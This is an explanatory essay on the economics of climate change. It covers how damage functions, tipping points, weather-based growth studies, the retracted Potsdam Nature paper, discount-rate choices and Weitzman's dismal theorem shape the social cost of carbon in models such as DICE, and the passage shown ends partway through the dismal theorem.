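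Keen (2026), in *Groupthink on the Economics of Climate Change*, still claims that all later papers repeated Nordhaus's mistake. That goes too far, since the statistical studies of the past fifteen years mostly use each country's total output, which includes indoor work. Keen's own estimate is weaker than his criticism. He argues that because fossil fuels supplied about 85 percent of the world's energy in 2020, stopping carbon dioxide emissions that year would have cut output by about 85 percent. This would be a cost of abatement, not of warming, and he assumes that nothing could replace the lost energy.

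A second method compares places instead of sectors. Researchers measure how incomes or farm profits vary between warm and cool regions today, then assume that a region that warms will come to resemble one that is already warm. Using this method, Robert Mendelsohn and colleagues found in 2000 that 2.5 °C of warming would benefit the world by about $145 billion a year, in an economy of $217 trillion.

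To show what is wrong with this, Keen ran a similar comparison for the American states. Florida, averaging 22.5 °C, and North Dakota, at 4.7 °C, had almost the same income per person, about $26,000, while New York, at 7.4 °C, had $43,300. Fitting a curve to all the mainland states gave a loss of 0.318 percent for each squared degree of difference from the national average. That is close to the coefficient in DICE-2023, but it mainly reflects the many other ways in which the states differ. Hot states can also buy food and machines from cooler ones, which helps less when the whole planet warms.

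In a Twitter exchange, Richard Tol, the economist who built the FUND model, defended comparing regions to estimate the effects of warming. He argued that climate can't be a main driver of income because Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich, and that anyone who sees no effect of climate across regions has little reason to expect one over time. Asked whether the world could manage 10 °C of warming, he replied, "We'd move indoors, much like the Saudis have." Tol's first point is a reasonable warning against blaming poverty on heat, but it doesn't show that a society whose cities, dams and farms were built for one climate could adapt cheaply to another within a century.

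*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) adds a physical limit that neither method accounts for. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a measure that combines heat and humidity, sweating no longer cools the body and a healthy person dies within hours. The paper cites research projecting that 5.5 °C of global warming would bring New York 55 days a year of deadly heat and humidity. Under Nordhaus's 2018 function, 6 °C of warming would reduce world income by about 8 percent.

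They also found that Nordhaus's revisions had repeatedly lowered estimated damage since the 1990s. By the coefficients they list, 4 °C of warming cost 6.9 percent of output in the 1999 version and 3.6 percent in the 2018 version. The 2023 revision raised the figure to 5.5 percent.

### Adding tipping points

A smooth curve implies that harm builds gradually. In the manual for the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus wrote that leaving out sharp thresholds was consistent with a 2008 survey of tipping points by the climate scientist Tim Lenton and others. In a popular 2013 book, he reported that the survey found no critical tipping points with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3 °C.

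Lenton is among the scientists who reject this reading in the review with Keen. The 2008 survey put the threshold for losing Arctic summer sea ice at between 0.5 and 2 °C of warming, and that for the Greenland ice sheet at between 1 and 2 °C. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt after passing the threshold, so warming this century could still commit it to melting. Nordhaus had apparently judged which elements were "critical" from another of Lenton's tables, which ranked their effects only relative to one another. Lenton is surely right about what the survey meant, but it did not address how much the tipping points would cost.

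*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) tried to estimate how much tipping points add to climate damage. The researchers found 52 economic papers that modeled at least one tipping point. Many did so crudely, for example as an arbitrary cut in world output, so the researchers kept only the 21 with some basis in physics. They rebuilt the tipping-point equations from some of those 21 papers in a single model covering eight tipping points, then ran it 10,000 times, with and without the tipping points.

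Together the eight raised the average social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from $52 to $65. More than half of the increase came from methane escaping from the seabed and about a third from thawing permafrost. The two ice sheets together added less than 5 percent, and the loss of the Amazon rainforest added 0.1 percent. Two effects lowered the figure. In the model, a slowdown of the Atlantic current that warms Europe spares some countries harmful heat, and as the area of snow and ice shrinks, less remains to be lost. Across all the assumptions tested, the average increase was 43 percent, and the social cost of carbon at least doubled in about a tenth of runs.

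Several of these numbers are small because the underlying papers have gaps. For the Amazon, the only cost the model counts is that of the carbon the dying forest releases, about five years' worth of current fossil-fuel emissions. Dietz and colleagues therefore say their total is probably an underestimate. In another study, Lenton and colleagues put experts' probabilities for tipping points into a version of DICE and found that tipping points could raise the social cost of carbon more than eightfold.

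*Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points*, a 2022 letter by Keen, Lenton and colleagues, disputes a curve fitted by Dietz's team, in which tipping points reduce consumption by about 1.4 percent at 6 °C of warming. Keen and his co-authors thought so small a loss inconceivable, because the Earth was last that warm some 40 million years ago. They also objected to the team's equation for damage to things without a market price, which came from an older model. That model's builders assumed that damage rises with the square of warming, because they then needed only one data point to set the curve, and they used a loss of 2 percent at 2.5 °C. Keen and his co-authors proposed using 2 percent at 0.5 °C instead, because the 2 percent came from environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by half a degree. With that change, losses become catastrophic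 at about 3.5 °C.

In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the 1.4 percent was in addition to the other damage from warming, and that most of their analysis did not use the borrowed equation. They also noted that the new calibration treated all American environmental spending in the 1990s as a response to climate change. Its results for present-day warming count against it too. At 1.43 °C, the warming DICE-2023 gives for 2025, the recalibrated quadratic would already put these losses at 16 percent, and the S-shaped curve that Keen and his co-authors prefer would put them at 20 percent. The two sides are close on the main point, since both believe that the 2021 figures are too low.

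Barrage and Nordhaus took their estimate of tipping point damages, 1 percent at 3 °C, from this study. They then assumed that these damages grow with the square of warming, like the other damages in DICE-2023. As a result, tipping points cause 4 percent damage at 6 °C in the model, nearly three times as much as in the study's fitted curve.

### Asking experts and pooling studies

When there is little direct evidence, a modeler can ask experts, as Nordhaus did in his 1994 survey. The 19 respondents were ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Their average estimate for 3 °C of warming by 2090 was a loss of 3.6 percent of world output, a figure the IPCC later included in its collection of damage estimates.

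Few respondents gave estimates close to that average. Economists from outside environmental economics expected a loss of 0.4 percent, while natural scientists expected 12.3 percent. Some economists thought that people could adapt to almost anything, and one put the impact in most scenarios at "essentially zero." One scientist refused to give numbers and marveled that economists could translate a single global temperature into an economic loss. The average depends mostly on how many people from each profession were invited.

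Economists now give larger damage estimates. In a 2021 survey by Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan of New York University, 738 economists who had published on climate change expected annual losses of about 5 percent of world output by 2075 if warming continued on its current trend. The larger sample makes the average more stable, but the respondents have read the same few studies and probably share those studies' errors.

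Pooling the studies has its own problems. Tol published an influential survey of damage estimates in 2009, and Nordhaus used it to set the damage function in the 2013 version of DICE. The survey contained mistakes, including dropped minus signs that turned losses into gains. Tol blamed "gremlins" and issued two corrections, the second in 2014, but the journal's editors still felt they had to publish their own note. According to the London School of Economics, Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat checked the survey in 2017 and found that 10 of its 21 estimates were inaccurate or impossible to replicate.

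Nordhaus and Moffat compiled a new collection of damage estimates for the next version of DICE. They searched EconLit, a database of economics papers, read about 1,700 abstracts, kept 11 studies and added others they knew about. Keen objects that searching EconLit excluded nearly everyone but economists. He also noticed that one of the additions, a loss of 2.8 percent at 3.4 °C, matches the output of a 2010 run of Nordhaus's own model. If the figure came from that run, the model's damage function was based partly on its own output.

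Only a couple of dozen estimates of climate damage exist, many by the same few people, so one bad or duplicate entry can change the shape of the fitted curve. The IPCC's 2014 collection had 19 estimates, ranging from a gain of 2.3 percent at 1 °C to a loss of 12.4 percent at 3.2 °C.

### Learning from hot years

Since about 2010, many economists have turned to weather records to compare a country's growth in hot years with its growth in cool years. The country's laws, history and geography hardly change between those years, so this method avoids the problem of comparing places like Florida and New York, which differ in more than temperature.

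The comparison's implications for 2100 depend on whether heat affects the *level* of output or its *growth*. Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year for 80 years without warming. If warming lowers the level of output by 3 percent, the economy ends up 3 percent poorer. If warming instead lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.7 percent a year, the economy ends up 21 percent poorer, and the gap keeps widening.

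Researchers try to tell the two apart by looking at what happens after a hot year. In a simple version, they estimate

Growth in year t = usual growth + β × (temperature in year t) + γ × (temperature in year t − 1)

If heat affects only the level of output, output falls in the hot year and recovers the next, so γ equals −β and the two effects cancel. If there is no recovery, γ is zero and each additional hot year takes away more growth. Real studies include more years because recovery may be slow.

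Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this approach in 2012, with about fifty years of data for well over a hundred countries. In poor countries, a year 1 °C warmer than usual lowered growth by about 1.3 percentage points, and output did not recover afterward. They found no clear effect in rich countries. Pindyck also finds a growth effect plausible for theoretical reasons, because some of the destruction is permanent and money spent on sea walls and air conditioning can't be spent on research or new factories.

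In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel allowed the effect of heat to vary with a country's climate. In data for 166 countries from 1960 to 2010, growth was highest at an average annual temperature of about 13 °C and fell increasingly steeply at higher temperatures. They projected that unchecked warming would leave average world income about 23 percent lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. In DICE-2023, the baseline loss for that year is 5 percent.

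DICE has no such growth effect. Dimitri Zenghelis, a Cambridge economist interviewed in Energi og Klima's *DICE*, says that damage in the model reduces output in one year and then "the slate is wiped clean." This exaggerates slightly, since lower output also reduces investment and therefore later capital. But Zenghelis expects real damage to destroy capital directly and slow productivity growth, and DICE includes neither effect.

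The meta-model of Dietz and colleagues has a setting that ranges from pure level effects to pure growth effects. The social cost of carbon changes little across most of that range, but it reaches thousands of dollars a ton with pure growth effects. In their 2022 reply, the modelers say this is almost a hundred times their main estimate, and that the latest evidence does not support pure growth effects.

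Part of that evidence is a 2021 paper by Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton, who estimated 800 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and output. They tested how well each version predicted data it had not been fitted to, and many did about equally well, including some with no temperature effect at all. Among the best performers, versions with growth effects projected changes in output by 2100 ranging from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain. Versions with level effects centered on losses of 1 to 3 percent, close to the older damage functions. When the researchers included temperatures from earlier years, the pattern looked more like a level effect.

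A level effect can still be large. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig argued in a May 2024 working paper that earlier studies should have measured global temperature instead of each country's own. Researchers can learn little from a hot year in one country about a hot year for the whole planet, when the oceans are warmer and storms, droughts and extreme heat strike many places at once. Using global temperature, they found that 1 °C of warming lowers world output by about 12 percent at the peak of the effect, some six years later, and they calculated a social cost of carbon of $1,056 a ton. In DICE-2023, going from 1 °C to 2 °C lowers output by about 1 percent. The weakness of the method is that there is only one global temperature for each year, or about sixty since 1960, so a few recessions that happened to follow warm years could distort the estimate.

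Tol's more recent survey, *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, finds that the older studies and the weather studies imply similar effects on growth. A modeler still has to decide whether a result from hot years applies to a century of warming. People can rebuild a city over decades but not in response to one hot summer, which would make the weather studies too pessimistic. However, the studies are too optimistic in that they miss the damage from rising seas and emptied aquifers, which a single hot summer doesn't cause.

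### The retraction of a *Nature* paper

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published the best-known estimate from weather data in *Nature* in April 2024. They used forty years of records from more than 1,600 regions, which gave them far more observations than national data, and let the effects of heat and rainfall on growth persist for several years. They concluded that past emissions and economic inertia had already committed the world to an income loss of 19 percent by mid-century, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. They put the loss at $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of holding warming to 2 °C. The damage function in DICE-2023 gives a loss of 1.6 percent at 2.15 °C of warming, the level its baseline reaches in 2050.

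The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the estimate for the damage function in the scenarios it released in November 2024. Banks and regulators use these scenarios to test how loans and investments would fare in a hotter world.

In August 2025 *Nature* published a comment by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who had traced much of the result to faulty economic data for Uzbekistan's regions in the late 1990s. When they left out Uzbekistan, the projected loss for mid-century fell from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent. A second critic, Christof Schötz, pointed out that neighboring regions share their weather and much of their economic fortune, so treating them as independent observations had made the estimate look more certain than it was.

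The three Potsdam researchers corrected the Uzbek data, added statistical controls and accounted for correlation between neighboring regions. Their central estimate of the income loss by mid-century fell slightly, to 17 percent, but the likely range widened to between 6 and 31 percent. They agreed that the changes were too large for a correction, and the journal retracted the paper in December 2025.

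The gap between the two corrections is more troubling than the bad data. Leaving Uzbekistan out gives an estimate of about 6 percent, while keeping it with corrected data and extra controls gives 17 percent. A country with well under 1 percent of the world's output should not change a global estimate that much. The difference suggests that even forty years of data from the other regions do not determine the long-run effect of heat very precisely. By then, the central banks' scenarios had relied on the original figure for a year.

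## Choosing a discount rate

The faulty Uzbek data changed the estimate of mid-century losses by a factor of about three. The discount rate can change the social cost of carbon by far more, and we can't determine the right rate from weather records. In DICE-2023, lowering the inflation-adjusted rate from 5 percent a year to 1 percent makes the social cost of carbon thirteen times as large.

### The Ramsey rule

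The DICE welfare formula already contains two reasons for giving a future dollar less weight: time preference and the falling value of an extra dollar as people grow richer. The Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out the theory in 1928, adds the two together:

discount rate = pure rate of time preference + consumption elasticity × growth

r = ρ + φ × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

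The rule follows from the welfare formula. An extra dollar adds c^(−φ) to the welfare of someone who consumes c. A year later the same person consumes c × (1 + g), so an extra dollar adds less, by a factor of (1 + g)^φ. The planner also divides next year's welfare by 1 + ρ because it comes later. A dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today, so

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^φ

For small percentages this is almost the same as the simple sum. With a time preference of 1 percent, an elasticity of 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the exact rate is 4.05 percent and the sum is 4 percent. If people stopped getting richer, the rate would be 1 percent. If they grew poorer, it could fall below zero, making a dollar of future harm count for more than a dollar today.

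### Where Stern and Nordhaus differ

In 2008 Nordhaus used a time preference of 1.5 percent and an elasticity of 2. Pindyck calculates that these values give a discount rate of 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent a year. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-run rate as 4.5 percent, which is what the same values imply if growth slows to 1.5 percent. The Stern Review set the elasticity at 1. It set time preference at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which at that annual rate is nearly 10 percent over a century.

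| | Time preference | Elasticity | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| DICE-2023 | 1% | 1.5 | about 1.9% | 3.9% on average | $22,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

At 3 percent, the middle rate that a US government working group adopted, the damage is valued at $52,000 today. Stern's rate justifies spending 53 times as much today to prevent the damage as Nordhaus's does, and their policy advice differed accordingly. Pindyck puts the social cost of carbon at about $20 or less in Nordhaus's 2008 work and above $200 in Stern's. He adds that Stern's assumptions about damage, warming and abatement costs were also outside the usual range.

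Less than half of the gap comes from the disagreement over whether future generations count as much as we do, although people often describe the whole dispute that way. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's time preference and changed nothing else, his rate would have fallen only to 4.1 percent, and the $1 million would have counted as $18,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from the elasticity, where the moral positions look reversed, because Nordhaus's higher elasticity gives more priority to the poor. Both men expected people in the future to be richer, so that priority favored the present.

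### What the rate does to the social cost of carbon

Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 at five constant discount rates, finding the best policy for each:

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Social cost of carbon, 2050 | Emissions prevented in 2050 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | $77 | 30% | 3.0 °C |
| 4% | $51 | $110 | 36% | 2.9 °C |
| 3% | $87 | $170 | 47% | 2.6 °C |
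| 2% | $170 | $289 | 64% | 2.2 °C |
| 1% | $429 | $609 | 72% | 1.85 °C |

Lowering the discount rate from 4 percent to 2 percent more than triples the 2020 figure. Nearly tripling the damage function, as in the Howard and Sterner variant, increases it by a factor of only two and a half.

Each step down the table adds more than the one before, and the hand calculation for one ton shows why. The $1.25 of yearly damage, growing by 2 percent a year, came to about $62 at a discount rate of 4 percent. At 3 percent it comes to $1.25 / (0.03 − 0.02), or $125. The total doubles because the one-point cut halves the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of damage. The cut also shifts the total toward later years, and the share from damage more than a century away rises from about a seventh to over a third.

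With Stern's numbers the gap is only 0.1 percentage points, and the same calculation gives $1,250 a ton, half of it from harm more than 690 years in the future. That figure is not trustworthy, because it assumes seven centuries of steady growth. But it shows that a very low rate can make the answer depend mainly on a period about which economists know almost nothing.

DICE responds less sharply to the discount rate than the hand calculation does, partly because a planner with a lower rate cuts emissions faster, which keeps the world cooler. Barrage and Nordhaus compared their results with draft estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made with different models and published in 2022. At the same discount rate, the two sets of estimates are nearly the same.

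### Reading the rate off markets

Nordhaus argues for a market rate because society could invest the money it would spend on climate projects elsewhere. At a discount rate of 1.4 percent, it is worth spending $249,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century. But $249,000 invested at 5.5 percent would grow to about $53 million over that century. People in the future could repair the damage and keep $52 million. On this view, using a low discount rate only for climate projects wastes money that could have helped the people those projects are supposed to protect.

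Barrage and Nordhaus therefore choose ρ and φ together, so that the model's interest rate matches the returns people actually earn. They say this does not mean they approve of the existing distribution of income, "just as a marine biologist normally makes no moral judgment" on what whales eat.

A lower rate also affects more than climate policy, because the planner uses it for every investment. At 1 percent, carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 are 48.3 billion tons, compared with 43.4 billion at 5 percent. This is probably because a more patient planner builds more factories and machines, which raises emissions before abatement catches up. Real households and firms don't save that much, so a model with a very low rate doesn't describe the actual economy. This strongly supports Nordhaus's position if the purpose is to project what will happen. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics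 of Climate Change*, concluded that Stern's call for immediate, drastic cuts would not hold under a more conventional discount rate.

However, the investment argument shows only that people in 2125 could be better off with the $53 million. No institution is holding that money for them. If this generation neither cuts emissions nor sets up the fund, people in 2125 will suffer the damage without the money to compensate for it.

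It is also unclear which market rate to use. Drupp and colleagues cite average returns from 1900 to 2016 of 0.8 percent a year on short-term government bills and 1.8 percent on government bonds. The bond return is much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's. Shares and private capital have earned more, mostly as a reward for risk, so the right rate for climate policy depends on what kind of risk the policy carries. If warming does the most damage in futures where the economy is large, cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when people are already rich, and those benefits should be discounted at a high rate, like the returns on shares. But cutting emissions works like insurance if warming is what makes the future poor, and the rate should then be lower than the return on safe bonds. The published version of DICE-2023 includes half of the risk premium, which treats climate policy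 as riskier than a safe bond but less risky than the economy as a whole.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was skeptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admitted. In *Discounting Nordhaus*, Thomas Michl objected to basing a planner's preferences on the return on capital. In the classical theory of growth, that return is determined by the saving of capital owners, so the planner would have their preferences, and Michl saw no reason why those should represent everyone's.

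### Arguing for the rate on ethical grounds

The other school starts from the welfare of the people affected. Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod thought that each generation's welfare should count equally, which makes ρ zero. A market rate can't refute that view, because people who haven't been born don't trade in markets. *Limitations of Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (DeCanio, Ackerman and colleagues, 2009) accepts that high rates may suit short-term financial decisions, but says that applying them across generations needs a separate defense.

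Some philosophers reject strict equality. One who answered a survey on discounting thought that giving more weight to the concerns of "those nearer and dearer to us" was morally acceptable and often required. Parents do this all the time. But this closeness doesn't decline at a steady yearly rate. I may feel closer to my grandchildren than to strangers in 2150, but I feel hardly any closer to strangers in 2150 than to strangers in 2200.

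A near-zero time preference can also imply that people today should make large sacrifices to prevent small losses in the distant future. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1 percent every year, starting in two centuries and lasting forever. Under Stern's values, people today should give up as much as 56 percent of a year's consumption to remove it, compared with less than 0.003 percent under Nordhaus's 2008 values. With Stern's elasticity of 1, losing 0.1 percent of consumption reduces welfare equally however rich people are, so only the time preference of 0.1 percent a year discounts later losses, and they add up over many centuries.

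This example is less damaging to equal treatment of generations than it looks. If the elasticity rises from 1 to 2 while Stern's time preference and growth rate stay the same, the discount rate becomes 2.7 percent and the sacrifice falls from 56 percent to about 0.4 percent. Someone can believe that generations count equally and still ask little of people today to prevent a tiny loss to much richer people in the distant future.

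### Is the choice arbitrary?

Pindyck thinks neither school can determine the number. Investor and consumer data suggest a time preference of 2 to 5 percent, but he doubts that figures drawn from people's own saving should determine what they owe to people a century from now. On ethics, he compares John, who saves a tenth of his income for his unborn grandchildren's education, with Jane, who spends everything on sports cars, boats and wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but Pindyck says they would be expressing their personal values, not economics. He therefore calls ρ a "policy parameter" that officials may make positive, zero or even negative. He finds that the elasticity ranges from about 1.5 to at least 4 in financial and macroeconomic research, and from about 1 to 3 if it represents aversion to inequality between generations.

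Taken separately, these ranges allow very different discount rates. A time preference of zero, an elasticity of 1 and growth of 1.5 percent give a rate of 1.5 percent, while the highest values give 13 percent, at which $1 million of damage in a century is worth about $5 today. But a modeler who accepts market evidence can't combine the highest values, because no economy has a safe interest rate near 13 percent. Markets limit the sum of the two terms much more tightly than either term alone. The remaining disagreement, between about 1 and 5 percent, is still enough to change the social cost of carbon thirteenfold.

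Drupp and colleagues asked specialists where in that range the rate should lie. In 2014 they contacted 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 gave numbers. Weitzman had earlier asked more than 2,000 economists for only a single rate and received answers from −3 to 27 percent. Drupp and colleagues asked separately for time preference, elasticity, growth, the safe interest rate and the discount rate, along with the lowest and highest discount rates each person could accept.

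The median recommended rate was 2 percent, which 77 percent of respondents found acceptable, but recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 percent. Thirty-one percent found Nordhaus's 4.5 percent acceptable, and 58 percent found Stern's 1.4 percent acceptable. The most common answer for the rate of time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. Four in five respondents thought that both ethics and market returns should play a part in choosing the discount rate.

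Few respondents relied on the Ramsey rule alone. The rule gives an average of 3.5 percent when applied to each respondent's own inputs, but they recommended an average of 2.3 percent. Only 36 recommended a rate that matched the rule. Some lowered the rate because growth is uncertain. Others argued that nature will become scarcer, and therefore more valuable, as people grow richer, and they recommended rates about one percentage point lower.

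The survey is good evidence that specialists do not regard all rates as equally reasonable, but it is less useful for choosing one. It is often quoted for its finding that 92 percent of respondents could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent, but rates in that range give a social cost of carbon anywhere from $429 down to $87. Drupp and colleagues also asked for a *risk-free* rate, which applies to benefits whose value is certain or which the analyst has already reduced to allow for risk. The published DICE-2023 starts from the survey's median of 2 percent and adds a risk premium to reach 4.5 percent, so a specialist could agree with both the median and Barrage and Nordhaus.

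Economists have no special authority on what one generation owes another, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. The mean recommended rate was 2.27 percent in both groups. The philosophers gave lower values for time preference and more weight to ethics, but their higher median elasticity pushed the rate back up. Only 11 philosophers gave a discount rate, so the close match in the averages may be partly due to chance. Several others disliked reducing the question to a few parameters.

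Nesje and colleagues then put both groups' values into an updated version of DICE. With the median time preference and median elasticity, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists. When they instead ran the model with each person's pair of values and took the median result, the figures were $112 and $130. Taking the medians before running the model rather than after roughly doubled the estimate.

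### Falling interest rates

A discount rate based on market rates has to change when they do. Because interest rates had fallen, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered time preference from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised the elasticity from 1.45 to 1.5. Their average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 was 3.9 percent, down from 4.2 percent in DICE-2016.

Bond returns can obscure the fall in interest rates, because existing bonds that pay the old, higher rates become more valuable when rates fall. According to the figures that Drupp and colleagues cite, government bonds returned 4.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2016, far above their long-run average, while short-term bills lost 0.5 percent a year. The high bond return is mostly a one-time gain from falling rates and is no guide to what a new bond would earn.

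Revising the discount rate in light of evidence is not arbitrary. But interest rates rose again after 2021, and a carbon price that followed the bond market would rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the climate. To value damage a century away, the modeler needs a forecast of interest rates over many decades, and that forecast is highly uncertain.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for the far future

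A planner who is uncertain about the discount rate cares about the average present value of future damage, not the average rate. Suppose the rate for the next hundred years will turn out to be either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal probability. Damage of $1 million in a century is worth about $370,000 today at 1 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent. The average is about $185,000, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7 percent. This is about nine times the $19,800 produced by discounting at the average rate of 4 percent.

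The effect grows with time. In the first year both cases count about equally, so the effective rate is close to 4 percent. After ten years it is just over 3 percent. After a century it is about 1 percent, because by then the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average. Economists call this a *declining discount rate*.

The decline in the effective discount rate depends on interest rates staying high or low for long periods. If each year's rate were an independent draw, high and low years would mostly cancel out and the effective rate would stay constant. *Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) examines two centuries of American interest rates and finds enough persistence to justify much lower rates for the distant future. Applied to a fixed path of climate damage, its schedule of rates raises the social cost of carbon for 2000 from $10.70 at a constant 4 percent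 to $19.50. Two later statistical models raise it to about $26 and $27, so the estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model.

The same uncertainty seems to call for a *higher* rate if the planner instead asks how much $1 invested today will be worth in a century. The two cases give $2.70 and $868, and the average corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. Christian Gollier and Weitzman showed in 2010 how to resolve this apparent contradiction. The planner must also consider how much an extra dollar is worth in each case. When the planner does this and people adjust their saving to the rate they face, both methods give a declining rate.

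The Ramsey rule leads to a similar conclusion by way of uncertain growth:

r = ρ + φ × g − ½ × φ × (φ + 1) × σ²

Here σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. A planner who fears a poor future saves more, which lowers the rate. With an elasticity of 2 and ordinary variation of 3.6 percentage points, the last term is only 0.4 percentage points. It becomes larger for distant years if slow growth tends to persist, which lowers the rate further. The rate in the DICE-2023 working paper also declines, from 4.5 percent in 2020 to 3.4 percent in 2100, but mainly because Barrage and Nordhaus expect growth to slow.

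Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, in *Should governments use a declining discount rate in project analysis?* (2014), called the arguments for a declining rate "compelling." The paper's thirteen signatories include Nordhaus, Pindyck, Tol and Weitzman, who disagree about much else in climate economics. The group agreed that the rate should decline over time but had not settled on a starting rate.

### A value judgment or an unknown fact

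The Ramsey rule combines facts and value judgments. Nobody yet knows what growth will be over the next century, though more research might improve the forecast. How much weight a person born in 2100 deserves is a value judgment that measurement can't settle. The elasticity is partly a judgment about inequality between generations, but economists also use it to measure attitudes to risk, which they can observe.

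Averaging over possible growth rates makes sense because only one of them will turn out to be true, but averaging over moral views is much harder to justify. If an analyst treats Stern's 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent as equally likely to be correct, the average present value of $1 million of damage in a century is $127,000. That corresponds to a rate of 2.1 percent, much closer to Stern's. In such a calculation, the lowest proposed rate dominates the valuation of the distant future, however few people agree with it. Weitzman built a schedule of declining rates from his survey answers in this way, giving each respondent equal weight, and economists have disputed the method ever since.

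Publishing the social cost of carbon at several rates, as Barrage and Nordhaus do, is more honest. A reader who rejects their time preference can use another row of the table. This answers part of Pindyck's complaint, because the assumption isn't hidden and anyone can change it. He is still right that DICE can't determine which row a government should use, and a regulator who needs a single price has to choose one and defend it. A table of results for different damage functions would help less. Readers can use their own values to decide how much a stranger's welfare in 2100 should count, but not to decide whether 6 °C of warming would destroy an eighth of the economy or half of it.

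## Allowing for catastrophe: the dismal theorem and its critics

DICE-2023 assumes that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 3 °C. The true figure could be much higher, and the damage function is least reliable at the temperatures that would follow. In 2009 Weitzman argued that this small chance of disaster could outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate. He proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of protecting the future is infinite, and he called this result the *dismal theorem*. Neither Weitzman nor his critics thought that society should spend without limit on the climate. They disagree about which of his assumptions to reject, some of which DICE shares.

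### From feedback to warming

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2 °C. But warming sets off further changes, called feedbacks. It melts ice, for example, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree. That extra warming causes more in turn, so the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which adds up to

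climate sensitivity = λ₀ / (1 − f)

where λ₀ is the original 1.2 °C. In 2007 Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this formula to explain why scientists find it so hard to rule out very high values. When f is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3 °C. Raising f to 0.7 gives 4 °C, 0.8 gives 6 °C, and 0.9 gives 12 °C.

Modest uncertainty about f therefore produces large uncertainty about warming. Suppose the uncertainty about f follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then f has about a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds to a climate sensitivity between 2 and 6 °C. The range for f is symmetric around 0.6, but warming could be 1 °C less or 3 °C more than the 3 °C that an f of 0.6 implies.

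The formula also produces a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than exponentially. For climate sensitivity to exceed some high value s, f has to lie within 1.2/s of 1. Doubling s halves that gap, and when s is large enough, this also halves the probability. In a normal distribution, by contrast, doubling the distance above the average from three standard deviations to six cuts the probability by a factor of more than a million.

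Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that 22 estimates of climate sensitivity cited in the IPCC's 2007 report gave, on average, a 5 percent chance of a value above 7 °C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor, f, to allow for carbon dioxide and methane that escape from soils and wetlands as the world warms. At 7 °C, f is 0.83, and the addition raises the warming to 11.5 °C. Weitzman settled on a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, roughly two centuries from now, and called the figures "wildly uncertain."

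Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to averaging the upper limits of the 22 studies. If the studies are even partly independent, combining their evidence should leave less uncertainty than the average study does. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that the studies use different models and methods, so they aren't repeated measurements of the same thing. He added that even a 2 percent chance of exceeding 6.4 °C would disturb him. Later evidence has favored Nordhaus on the numbers, since the IPCC's 2021 report gives 2 to 5 °C as the very likely range. But the report does not rule out higher values, and the theorem requires only that they remain possible.

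### The theorem step by step

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, c, is uncertain and measured after climate damage. As in DICE, an extra dollar is worth c^(−φ), but in Weitzman's model the consumption elasticity φ also measures risk aversion. If φ is 2, people living on 1 percent of today's consumption value an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as people do now.

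To guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future, people today should give up an amount equal, ignoring time preference, to the average of c^(−φ) over all possible futures. Economists call this average *expected marginal utility*.

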